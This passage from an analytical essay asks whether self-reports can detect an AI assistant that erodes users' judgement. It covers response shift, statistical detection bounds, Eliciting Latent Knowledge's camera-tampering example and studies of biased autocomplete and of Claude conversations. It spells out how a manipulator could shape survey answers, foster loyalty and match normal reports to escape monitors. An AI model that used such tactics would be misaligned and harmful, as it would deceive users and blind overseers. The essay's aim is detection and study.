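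The same formula can account for Ruth's rise from 5.1 to 6.3. If her agency hadn't changed, a 23% fall in her standard would produce the whole increase. If her agency had halved, it would take a 61% fall.

An assistant could lower Owen's standard without saying anything false, for example by mentioning, whenever he felt uneasy about deferring, that many people never look at their pensions. *Response shifting*, a 2026 review of 14 interview and mixed-methods studies, links changes in patients' standards to similar comparisons, either with people in poorer health or with their own earlier condition.

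Lowering a standard is sometimes reasonable. Owen may have learned that his old ideal of deciding everything alone was silly. But his score would change in the same way if a manipulator had lowered his standard through steady comparisons.

Evidence on how much response shift matters comes mostly from health research. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies, of which 89 gave enough information to compare results before and after adjusting for it. The adjustment altered a conclusion in 61 of them (69%), usually about the size or statistical significance of a change, but altered a decision, such as whether a treatment worked, in only 8%. *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures*, a commentary on this research, reports that effects were typically small but varied widely. Owen's standard therefore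 moved much further than a typical patient's, though nobody was trying to move the patients' standards.

One common remedy is to ask people to rate their earlier selves again, using their current standard. Howard and colleagues proposed this in 1979, after people rated themselves as more dogmatic following a course meant to make them less so. In interviews, the participants said the course had helped, and the researchers suspected that it had taught them to recognise dogmatism in themselves. With this method, Owen would now give his former self the maximum of 7 and his present self 5.5, so his ratings would show the loss.

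This works only if he remembers what he used to be like. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so typically moved towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones. Vanier and colleagues describe a related theory that people reconstruct the past from their present state and their beliefs about how they have changed. If Ruth believes that her assistant has freed her, she may remember having been less free than she was.

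### What anchoring vignettes can correct

Another remedy, which doesn't depend on memory, is to use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of fictional people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues described the method in 2004. In their best-known example, people rated how much say they felt they had in government. Respondents in China rated themselves higher than respondents in Mexico did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared each person's self-rating with her ratings of the same fictional citizens.

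One vignette in a questionnaire about agency might describe Dana, who lets her brother pick her investments, reads the summaries he sends, and overruled him once last year. Suppose her agency is 40. Owen would give her a 4 by his old standard of 80 and a 7 by his new standard of 40. His score for himself is the same as before, but it used to be higher than Dana's and is now lower, so the researcher can see that something has changed.

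The correction assumes that Owen judges himself and Dana by the same standard. He might not if the assistant had persuaded him that deferring is weak in other people but sensible for him, given how good his assistant is. Health researchers have used vignettes only occasionally. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* found them in two of 35 studies of cancer patients, and Verdam and colleagues caution that using vignettes to adjust a score is not straightforward.

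Vignettes have a more basic limit, which appears if Owen's standard stays at 80 but he misjudges his own agency. He believes it is still 60 when it has fallen to 30.

| | Actual agency | Believed agency | Standard | Owen's score | His rating of Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 60 | 60 | 80 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Afterwards, with a lower standard | 30 | 30 | 40 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Afterwards, unaware of the loss | 30 | 60 | 80 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

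His answers in the bottom row match his answers from before he had an assistant. He judges Dana correctly because the researcher has told him everything relevant about her. Nobody has given him a similar description of himself, and more vignettes wouldn't provide one.

### When the damaged faculty has to notice the damage

An extreme form of this ignorance is anosognosia, in which a person with brain damage is unaware of her own deficit. Some people whose left arm is paralysed after a stroke insist that they can move it. If a doctor asks them to raise it, they may say that they have done so, or that they are tired. They aren't lying, and many give sensible answers about other things. The condition often fades within days or weeks.

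The parallel with judgement is perhaps clearest in some people with severe aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They speak fluently but make little sense, and don't seem to realise it. Recognising nonsense requires understanding speech, which the damage has also impaired. A broken leg, by contrast, doesn't impair a person's ability to tell that it is broken.

Eroded judgement would resemble the aphasia. To notice that she no longer questions her assistant's advice, Ruth would have to examine some of it and recognise which parts she should have questioned. If her judgement is badly eroded, she can't do this reliably, so the advice will look fine to her and she will see nothing to report.

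Anosognosia shows that people can be sincerely and drastically wrong about themselves, and that the error can be confined to one ability. It doesn't show that an AI assistant can cause similar errors. Ruth has no brain damage and could probably understand her fall from 74% to 52% on the practice decisions if she were shown the results, but she would need someone else to mark the decisions.

According to *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology*, psychiatric patients may see their symptoms differently as they recover and think more clearly, which can change how they answer questions about them. Similarly, if Ruth stopped using her assistant and then felt less autonomous, she might be getting her judgement back.

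### Choosing an answer

So far Ruth has written down what she believes. But people sometimes write something they don't believe, even when their judgement is intact.

Owen, for example, might suspect that he defers too much and still circle a 6 out of loyalty, because the assistant kept him company through a bad winter and he doesn't want a low score to count against it. Another user might do the same out of fear that the company will restrict her account, or that the assistant will read her answers and become colder. An assistant could encourage either feeling by telling users, shortly before a survey, how much it hopes to go on working with them.

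Researchers can check to some extent whether people are holding back in their reports. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so. The researchers asked increasingly direct questions and finally explained the trick, which gave people every excuse to admit that they had noticed. A developer could encourage frankness by offering anonymity or having an outside body run the survey. Some users would be franker with their relatives.

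The wish to appear consistent is harder to remove. Ruth has told her friends that the assistant was the best decision she ever made, and a low score would mean taking that back. Petitmengin and colleagues write that such self-justification can win other people's respect and can relieve the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Anonymity weakens the first motive but not the second, because Ruth would still have to admit the mistake to herself.

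Giving the same answer repeatedly may also change what Ruth believes. The essay writers in Bem and McConnell's experiment came closer to holding views they had only been asked to defend, if they felt free to refuse. An assistant could exploit this by inviting Ruth to write a few lines on why the arrangement suits her, while reminding her that she can refuse. By the next questionnaire, she may sincerely believe what she wrote.

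### Measures that don't ask

If answers are unreliable, researchers could try to measure agency without asking about it. The most common implicit measure is temporal binding. When people act voluntarily, the time between the action and its effect seems shorter to them than it is, and many researchers treat a stronger illusion as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Few people know about the illusion, so loyalty and fear are unlikely to affect it much.

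Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an online artificial partner*, compared this measure with ordinary ratings in two online experiments. Dolan (2026) describes the task in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. Participants had to press a key to stop a growing shape before it turned red and cost them many points. They worked either alone or with a partner called Bobby, a smiling digital face that could also stop the shape if it became dangerously large. After each round, participants estimated a short time interval by holding down the space bar, then rated their control over the outcome from 0 to 100.

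The two measures moved in opposite directions. When Bobby could act, the 123 participants in the first experiment rated their control lower, but their time estimates showed stronger binding. The second experiment, with 102 new participants, found the same result and added a condition in which Bobby could only watch. In that condition, both measures matched those from when participants worked alone, so the effect came from Bobby's ability to act, not his face.

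A developer would conclude from the ratings that the partner had reduced people's sense of agency, but from the time estimates that it had increased it. Le and colleagues suggest that both measures are working properly. They think the ratings reflect how much responsibility people consciously assign to themselves, while binding reflects how strongly people represent the causal link between an action and its effect. That link might matter more when someone else could also have acted. The task was simple, and the researchers didn't compare Bobby with a human partner.

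Other work suggests that the feeling of agency can depend more on the movement than on the goal. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect movement had produced them. Ruth's movements are always correct. She reads the recommendation, moves the cursor to the right button and presses it.

Suppose that on Monday she compares the charges on two funds and buys the cheaper one. Late on Thursday night, she buys an expensive fund because the assistant has told her that only confident investors choose it. Each time she presses the same button, and the confirmation appears after the same short delay. She causes both purchases equally, so we have no reason to expect weaker binding on Thursday. Even a perfect implicit measure, which would avoid any distortion in her answers, would record only how strongly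 she felt that she had acted. Someone would have to look at the funds to find out whether she had judged well.

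## Why self-reports cannot rule out a successful manipulator

Suppose a researcher has used every known method to remove distortions from Ruth's answers. Ruth understands the questions, doesn't want to protect the assistant, and circles the numbers she believes are right. The researcher now knows how Ruth assesses herself. But her self-assessment is evidence about her judgement only if people with eroded judgement assess themselves differently from people with intact judgement, and a manipulator may be able to remove that difference.

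### The argument in steps

1. Before a person can report on her agency, she has to form a belief about it, and she forms that belief with her own judgement.
2. Manipulation can erode this judgement.
3. A group of people with eroded judgement can arrive at the same mix of self-assessments as a similar group whose judgement is intact.
4. A report carries information about a person's judgement only through her self-assessment.
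5. Where 3 and 4 hold, the two groups give every possible answer equally often, so no way of reading the answers can tell them apart.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. It claims only that such a match can happen, and Owen's case shows one way. He overestimated his own agency, kept his old standard, and scored 5.5 both before and after the loss. If every user with eroded judgement were like him, their answers as a group would match the ones they would have given with their judgement intact. A successful manipulator here means one that erodes its users' judgement and leaves their self-assessments matching in this way, whether or not it intends either.

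The fourth premise is an idealisation. It fails if erosion affects the report in some other way, for example if users whose judgement has eroded skip more questions or fill the comment box with phrases the assistant often uses. A researcher can learn something from such habits, but this evidence is separate from what the users think of their own agency.

### A bound on every possible test

Let $E$ be a person's condition, which is either eroded or intact. It affects her judgement $J$, with which she forms a self-assessment $S$, which she then expresses in a report $R$:

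$$E \rightarrow J \rightarrow S \rightarrow R$$

Each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it, which is the fourth premise in symbols. The arrow from $J$ to $S$ covers noticing influences, explaining one's choices and comparing oneself with a standard, and the last arrow covers choosing a number to circle.

A test is any rule that flags some reports and passes the rest, such as a rule that flags every score below 4 or a machine-learning model that uses all the answers at once. Its detection rate is the share of users with eroded judgement it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of users with intact judgement it flags. Flagging 30% of users at random, without looking at their reports, would give a rate of 30% for both, so a test is informative only to the extent that the two rates differ.

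Write $P_1$ for the distribution of reports among eroded users and $P_0$ for the distribution among intact users. Then every test satisfies

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; TV(P_1, P_0) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_r \lvert P_1(r) - P_0(r)\rvert$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For any set of answers, there is a gap between how often eroded users and intact users give an answer in that set, and the total variation distance is the largest such gap. A test flags one set of answers, so its gap can't be larger than that, which proves the inequality. The distance is 0 if the two groups give each answer equally often and 1 if they never give the same answer.

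This result is standard in statistics. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to software that monitors AI agents using only selected parts of what an agent did. If healthy and failing runs look the same in those parts, no monitor restricted to them can tell the runs apart. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use the same bound for telling human writing from machine writing, and note that one rule always reaches it. For self-reports, that rule would flag every answer that is at least as common among users with eroded judgement as among users with intact judgement. The bound is therefore achievable, but a researcher can apply the rule only by knowing how both groups answer.

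A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, explains why the difficulty can't be fixed further along the chain. As *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) puts it, transforming data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions". The transformation may itself be random. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) states the theorem for any process that adds randomness and for several measures of distance, including total variation. For the chain above, it gives

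$$TV(R) \le TV(S) \le TV(J)$$

where each term is the distance between eroded and intact users at that point. Suppose the distance between their self-assessments is 0.5, and a fifth of each group tick boxes at random. The distance between their reports is then 0.4, because random ticking dilutes the difference by a fifth. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) calls the largest share of a distance that can survive such a step its contraction coefficient, which is 0.8 in this case. A better questionnaire could raise the coefficient to 1 and recover the full 0.5. If the distance between self-assessments is 0, the distance between reports is 0 whatever the coefficient.

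The bound applies to the reports and holds without the chain. Even if a manipulator failed to equalise self-assessments, it could therefore escape detection by making the users who had doubts too loyal to mention them.

### What a low score is worth

Suppose an assistant has eroded the judgement of 5% of its users, and that 10% of intact users report low autonomy, perhaps because they have demanding jobs or small children. If $a$ is the share of eroded users who report low autonomy, the probability that a user with a low report is eroded is

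$$P(\text{eroded} \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.05\,a}{0.05\,a + 0.95 \times 0.10}$$

Suppose a manipulator has eroded the judgement of 50 out of 1,000 users, and 95 of the other 950 report low autonomy. If 60% of the 50 also report low autonomy, they account for 30 of the 125 low reports, or 24%. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

| Eroded users who report low autonomy | Chance of erosion after a low report | Chance of erosion after any other report | Total variation distance |
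|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 2.3% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 2% | 1% | 5.4% | 0.08 |

In the top row, the questionnaire works as its users hope. A low report makes erosion almost five times as likely as before, although three out of four people who give one still have intact judgement. In the middle row, the probability of erosion stays the same whatever the person reports.

In the bottom row, 95 intact users report low autonomy but only one eroded user does, so, contrary to the usual reading, a complaint is evidence that the user's judgement is intact. This is because a user has to notice that the assistant is steering her before she can complain about it. A developer who looked for damage among the people who complained would mostly interview the users who least needed help.

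The developer also can't tell from the questionnaire which row applies. To learn that 60% of users with eroded judgement report low autonomy, someone must first identify a group of such users by other means. The overall share of low reports doesn't show which row applies either. If 10% of all users report low autonomy, the assistant may have eroded nobody's judgement, or it may have eroded the judgement of half the users and left their answers matching everyone else's.

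### Too much contentment

So far we have only separated low reports from all others, but scores can also be suspiciously high. Suppose users with intact judgement fall into three bands, and two manipulators produce the following answers among users whose judgement they have eroded.

| | Low | Middling | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact users | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Eroded by an overeager manipulator | 2% | 28% | 70% |
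| Eroded by a matching manipulator | 10% | 70% | 20% |

The overeager manipulator has almost eliminated complaints, but its users give so many very high scores that they stand out. The total variation distance is 0.5, the same as when 60% of eroded users reported low autonomy. A researcher who flagged every very high score would pick out 70% of the eroded users and 20% of the intact ones. About 16% of the people flagged would be eroded, compared with 5% of all users. The worst case for the researcher is therefore the manipulator in the bottom row, whose users complain as often as everyone else.

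People who hide secret messages inside innocent ones have the same problem. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detecting them as a statistical test, and measures a hiding method's security by how closely the distribution of altered messages matches that of ordinary ones.

A manipulator can match the normal answers without careful calculation by leaving people's opinions of themselves alone. Someone who doesn't notice that her judgement has declined will probably go on giving the answers she always gave. Ruth's score rose from 5.1 to 6.3, but it would have stayed at 5.1 if she had noticed nothing and enjoyed nothing, so a successful manipulator need not change the score that much.

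Even that trace is hard to use, because some users whose judgement is intact are also very content. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) analyses the same problem for universities trying to catch essays written by AI. A marker usually doesn't know how a particular student writes, and some honest students write much as an AI does. Suppose that a tenth of students are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the AI's writing. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of the essays by those students, or at least 750 false accusations among 10,000 students. The figures are illustrative, and Garland stresses that nobody has measured the real ones.

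For Ruth's assistant, the students who write like an AI correspond to the users whom a good adviser has really helped, and perhaps to people like the monk, who gave up most of his decisions and is glad of it. If these people's answers are within 0.05 of those given by the overeager manipulator's users, any rule that flags 80% of the manipulator's users will also flag at least 75% of these people. If a researcher insists that no intact person face more than a 1% chance of a false alarm, then by Garland's second result the test can detect at most 6% of the eroded users.

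### Earlier versions of the argument

Alignment researchers have described the same difficulty in other settings. The best-known version is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while its operators watch through a camera. The AI searches for plans that will look good to the operators, and one such plan is to tamper with the camera and let the diamond be stolen.

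To predict what the camera would show, the AI must have worked out that the camera will mislead. So the operators want to train a part of it, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator answers from what the AI has worked out, while the human simulator answers with whatever a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in training, so the training data can't favour the direct translator. They differ only when a person can't see the tampering in the video, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

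A self-report of agency resembles the human simulator's answer because both give the researcher what someone would believe given what she can see, and that belief may be the same whether things have gone well or badly. The cases differ in that the vault's operators have sound judgement but a bad camera, while Ruth may have good information about her purchases but lack the judgement to see what is wrong with them. The vault's AI also holds the truth, so there is something to elicit from it, whereas Ruth may hold no belief, even a buried one, that her judgement has declined.

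An appendix to the same report comes closer to Ruth's situation. Christiano and colleagues write that a person who looks at herself a day from now can tell that she has eaten and that nobody has shot her, but not necessarily whether someone has talked her into a position she wouldn't really endorse. They exclude this kind of manipulation from the version of the problem they try to solve, and suggest a way to avoid it without having to recognise it.

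In one example, a brilliant marketer's ten-second advertisement leads someone, five years later, to devote her time to making paperclips. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. But she could have watched any number of other advertisements instead, and beforehand she would not have cared which. In nearly all of those possible lives, she ends up thinking a world full of paperclips would be bad. Her conclusion in the one life where she disagrees is therefore suspect, even though nobody can say how the advertisement worked.

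A developer could try a rough version of this by randomly assigning similar people to different assistants. If only one assistant's users came to believe that fund charges don't matter, the belief would be suspect however free those users felt. The method compares users' conclusions instead of asking them whether they have been influenced. Its weakness, as Christiano and colleagues point out, is that an unusual conclusion may be the right one, reached under the only conditions in which people can think properly. They compare these conditions to the air people need to stay sane. If we averaged over every possible atmosphere, madness would be the normal result.

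The report's three researchers reason about the worst case because a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may fail quickly, with little warning, once the systems can. The UK's AI Security Institute gives another reason in its discussion of AI agents that do alignment research: optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An assistant that its developer selects for good reviews may be under similar pressure.

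Mitelut and colleagues distinguish feeling in control from being in control. They write that the sense of agency lets a person tell whether she or somebody else moved her arm, but doesn't help her find out whether another agent has shaped her goals. They draw on a theory in which the brain unconsciously compares the predicted result of an action with the observed one. The person can't inspect this comparison and has access only to the feeling it produces.

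Two other papers give reason to expect the problem from ordinary systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems deployed among people will change people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it, so researchers need models that represent the change explicitly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so.

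### Five repairs that leave the problem in place

A survey researcher can add more measures, but most of them only make people's reports match their self-assessments more closely. At best, they show exactly what the person believes.

Adding more items reduces the effect of careless ticks and odd readings of single questions. If any one of Ruth's answers typically misses her real opinion by 1.2 points, the average of eight such answers will miss it by about 0.4, and the average of 32 by about 0.2, provided the errors are unrelated. But the average still approaches her self-assessment, even if that self-assessment is wrong.

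Chakraborty and colleagues show that enough data can distinguish two distributions that differ only slightly, provided the samples are independent and the distributions are not identical. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of samples. This result doesn't apply to the longer questionnaire, because Ruth's 32 answers all depend on one self-assessment and so aren't independent evidence about her judgement.

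Answers from different users can be independent, and a larger survey helps if the manipulator is clumsy. If 60% of users with eroded judgement report low autonomy, 12.5% of all the assistant's users will report it, compared with 10% of similar people who don't use the assistant. A survey of about 2,500 people in each group would detect that difference roughly four times in five. If the manipulator gets users with eroded judgement to answer as other people do, both figures are 10%, and even surveying the whole country wouldn't help.

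Better wording prevents misunderstandings about what counts as a decision, and it can make questions more direct. But even if a researcher asks Ruth outright whether she could tell good advice from bad, she has to use that same judgement to answer.

Some questionnaires include a lie scale, a set of statements that almost nobody can honestly accept, such as "I have never been late." A respondent who accepts several of them is probably presenting herself too favourably, and the researcher can discount her other answers. This can detect deliberate misrepresentation, but Ruth, whose judgement a manipulator has eroded, is sincerely mistaken. She admits that she is sometimes late and passes the check, yet she is still wrong about her judgement. If anything, the lie scale makes matters worse, because the researcher now trusts her answer more.

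Anonymity can bring the answer Owen circles closer to what he believes, but it won't change his answer if he sincerely believes that he runs his own life as much as he ever did.

Surveying the same people repeatedly corrects for fixed habits, such as circling a 6 for everything, because the researcher can compare each person's answers over time. It also reveals any decline that the person notices. Owen noticed none, so monthly surveys over two years would have returned 5.5 every time. Repeated surveys also carry a risk if the assistant can read the answers, because each round would show it which users had begun to have doubts.

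Anchoring vignettes belong on the same list. They correct for a change in the standard a person uses to rate herself, but not for her being wrong about herself. A researcher who used all of these methods together would have an excellent measure of felt autonomy.

### Where the limit weakens

Many manipulated people notice the manipulation, resent it and complain. A developer would be wrong to dismiss their complaints because of the bottom row of the first table, which is one possibility among several. The argument shows only that a lack of complaints doesn't rule out a successful manipulator. Experiments are needed to find out how close real systems come to the worst case.

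Partial erosion is easier to detect. Suppose a fifth of eroded users keep enough judgement to sense that something is wrong and report low autonomy 60% of the time, while the rest do so 10% of the time, as intact users do. Eroded users as a group then report low autonomy 20% of the time, and a low report raises the chance of erosion from 5% to 9.5%. This signal is weak, but a large survey could find it.

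Even if Ruth can no longer question her assistant, she may still take her sister seriously. If her sister remarks that Ruth never used to buy anything without reading the charges, that could change Ruth's self-assessment, and the assistant doesn't control what her sister says. The remark would have less effect if the assistant had already persuaded Ruth that her family doesn't understand money.

Reports made before the erosion are unaffected by it, so they supply the baseline. While her judgement was intact, Ruth could also have listed the changes she would want someone to warn her about, such as no longer comparing charges or talking to fewer people before a large purchase. Someone else could later check her behaviour against the list. Christiano and colleagues similarly propose separating the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it, so that making those people easy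 to please can't improve the evaluation. But Ruth may have changed her mind for good reasons since then, as the monk did before he took his vow, and her earlier self has no automatic right to overrule her.

A person may recover her judgement after she stops using an assistant, and can then report things about that period that she couldn't have reported at the time. Such reports arrive late and come only from people who left, so a manipulator that is good at keeping its users will produce few of them. Former users can also blame the assistant for effects it didn't have, much as the viewers in Nisbett and Wilson's film experiment blamed a noise that hadn't affected their ratings. Still, if people who leave one assistant regularly describe the same loss of judgement, and people who leave its competitors don't, that is evidence current users could not have provided.

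The limit weakens most when the researcher stops asking for an opinion about agency. Ruth can say how much her fund charges each year, what other funds she considered, and how many people she consulted without judging how free she is. These answers are still self-reports, but they don't depend on $S$. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) takes a related approach by treating the shift in a user's beliefs as a measurable effect of manipulation, so users don't have to recognise the manipulation. Good reasons shift beliefs too, so someone would still have to find out whether they or manipulation caused the shift.

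The bound still applies, but to a wider set of answers. *Blind to What They Can Fix* observes that it covers everything a monitor receives, and Garland likewise concludes that monitors need richer evidence, since a better detector can't help. Suppose nine in ten intact users know roughly what their fund charges, but only three in ten eroded users do. A wrong answer then raises the chance that a user is eroded from 5% to about 27%, even if both groups score the same on felt autonomy.

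A manipulator would have to teach its users the charges to evade a question about them. It might do so if it knew which questions were coming, and Ruth could then recite a figure that plays no part in her decisions. But leaving her opinion of herself unchanged would no longer be enough to avoid detection. If asked how many people she consulted about her last large purchase, she would truthfully write "one" and see nothing in the number to worry about.

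## What experiments show about AI influence that users miss

Some of the clearest experiments on whether people miss the influence of current AI systems have used autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a writer's sentence. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people to write about disputed issues and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those people's opinions moved towards the assistant's side, and most of them noticed neither the slant in the suggestions nor its effect on them.

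### Autocomplete that moved opinions

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group wrote with an assistant, built on GPT-3.5 and set to favour testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept with the tab key. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list and then wrote alone. Afterwards, everyone took a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

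People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The same was true of the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. They chose to refuse them, so they may have differed from the others to begin with, but just seeing the suggestions seems to be enough to shift people's views sometimes.

The suggestions often contained reasons. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone types "In my view" and the assistant proposes that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Part of the shift may therefore be ordinary persuasion, which isn't manipulation as defined here. But people who got the assistant's arguments in a list changed their views less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect.

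In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their opinions weeks before the writing task. The researchers then assigned each of them one of four topics, including fracking and voting rights for felons, and used GPT-4 for the suggestions. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group didn't.

About three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The evidence that it had also came from their own statements. The researchers asked people what they thought about fracking, and compared the answers with those of a control group or with the same people's earlier answers. Participants could report their opinions but not where those opinions had come from, so their errors belong to the steps of noticing and attribution. Comparing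 stated opinions did not depend on those steps, much as a question about fund charges would not depend on Ruth's view of herself.

The comparison works only for groups. If one writer moves from 3 to 4 on fracking, the cause may be something she remembered reading last year.

To judge how informative the question about balance is, we also need to compare the three-quarters figure with the share of people who would call an assistant balanced when it really is. If that share is 90%, the total variation distance between the two groups' answers is 0.15 and the question provides a little information, but if it is 75%, the question provides none.

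The same team warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised her, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. She suggests that people may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find the slanted arguments easier to recall. If either of the first two explanations is right, a warning about the assistant could fail because the writer now takes her view from her own essay, like the essay writers in Bem and McConnell's experiment.

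*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion. Jakesch worked on both studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence than a third study involving Jakesch.

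These experiments support the claim that people can miss an influence and wrongly explain their own opinions, but they do not show that anyone's judgement was eroded. A person can change her mind about fracking under a hidden influence and still be as able as before to question the next suggestion. The researchers also measured opinions only in the short term.

### Knowing better

Even if Ruth knows more about money than most people know about fracking, her experience may protect her less than she expects. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices swayed both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the neighbourhood or their professional judgement. A questionnaire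 about influence would therefore have ranked the agents as more independent.

Requarth also describes a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, in which a computer praised people playing a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Those players still rated their own performance higher than players who got neutral feedback did. In a more recent study, people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission test questions. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

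An expert can reject a suggestion that gets the facts wrong, and none of these studies shows that knowledge is useless. But Requarth argues that spotting a bad suggestion is different from noticing that the suggestions have changed which problems seem worth thinking about.

### Conversations with a real assistant

Participants in an experiment on fracking have little at stake. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about people with real problems. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

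The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. An assistant creates potential for reality distortion if it confirms a user's theory that his colleagues are spying on him. It creates potential for value judgement distortion if a user asks who is right in a quarrel and it pronounces her partner toxic, and for action distortion if it writes her break-up message and she sends it unchanged.

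Another AI model first filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for every kind of potential. It also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers ran the same analysis on a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

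| | Reality distortion | Value judgement distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential, December sample | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that it became real, December sample | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |
| Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Approval where it showed signs of becoming real | Above average | Below average | Below average |

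Severe cases were rare, but Anthropic estimates that mild potential of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Rates also varied by topic, with moderate or severe potential appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but fewer than 1% of those on software.

### How far to trust the classifier

These rates depend on the accuracy of Claude's ratings. To check them, one person rated 50 conversations on the three kinds of potential and on four related factors, such as emotional attachment to the assistant. Claude gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because, with only four levels, a rater who called everything mild would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe.

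When severe cases are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can also distort their count. The rate for severe reality distortion potential amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude had wrongly rated just 0.5% of the 110,000 conversations as severe, about 550 of those 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The analysis also missed cases, because the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations in which the full analysis would have found moderate or severe potential.

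The evidence is weaker for signs that distortion actually occurred. Sharma and colleagues tuned the classifiers for these signs on only a handful of examples, and they found no positive examples for value judgements. They warn against treating their figures as precise.

### What users approved of

The approval ratings are the most relevant finding on self-reports. Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to a conversation that might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions. People who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it also rated their conversations above average. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found that most of these people still held the belief and expressed no regret. Thumbs-down ratings would therefore have been a poor way for a developer to find these users.

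This fits the third premise of the argument, that people whom an assistant has led astray can report on the assistant as favourably as everyone else. Their reports were more favourable, as were those of the overeager manipulator's users. But a thumbs up is poor grounds for suspicion, because people also give one when an answer has helped them.

Users who had sent a message they came to regret gave fewer thumbs up than average. This is not safe evidence that people notice distorted actions but not distorted beliefs, because the classifier used regret as one of its signs of distorted action. People who write "it wasn't me" about a message they have just sent are unlikely to praise the assistant that wrote it, and users who felt no regret, or felt it only a month later, would mostly have been missed. The method may also have raised the ratings for distorted beliefs, since the signs that someone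 had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes".

Most users never rate a conversation, and those who do tend to have had an unusually good or bad one. The rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked the part that was harmless. The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a different answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues found the pattern in every subject area, so a preference for talking about relationships doesn't explain it. In a separate test, a model trained to imitate human preferences didn't reliably favour the less disempowering answers either.

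Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have grown more willing to discuss painful subjects. Users may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

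### Potential is not erosion

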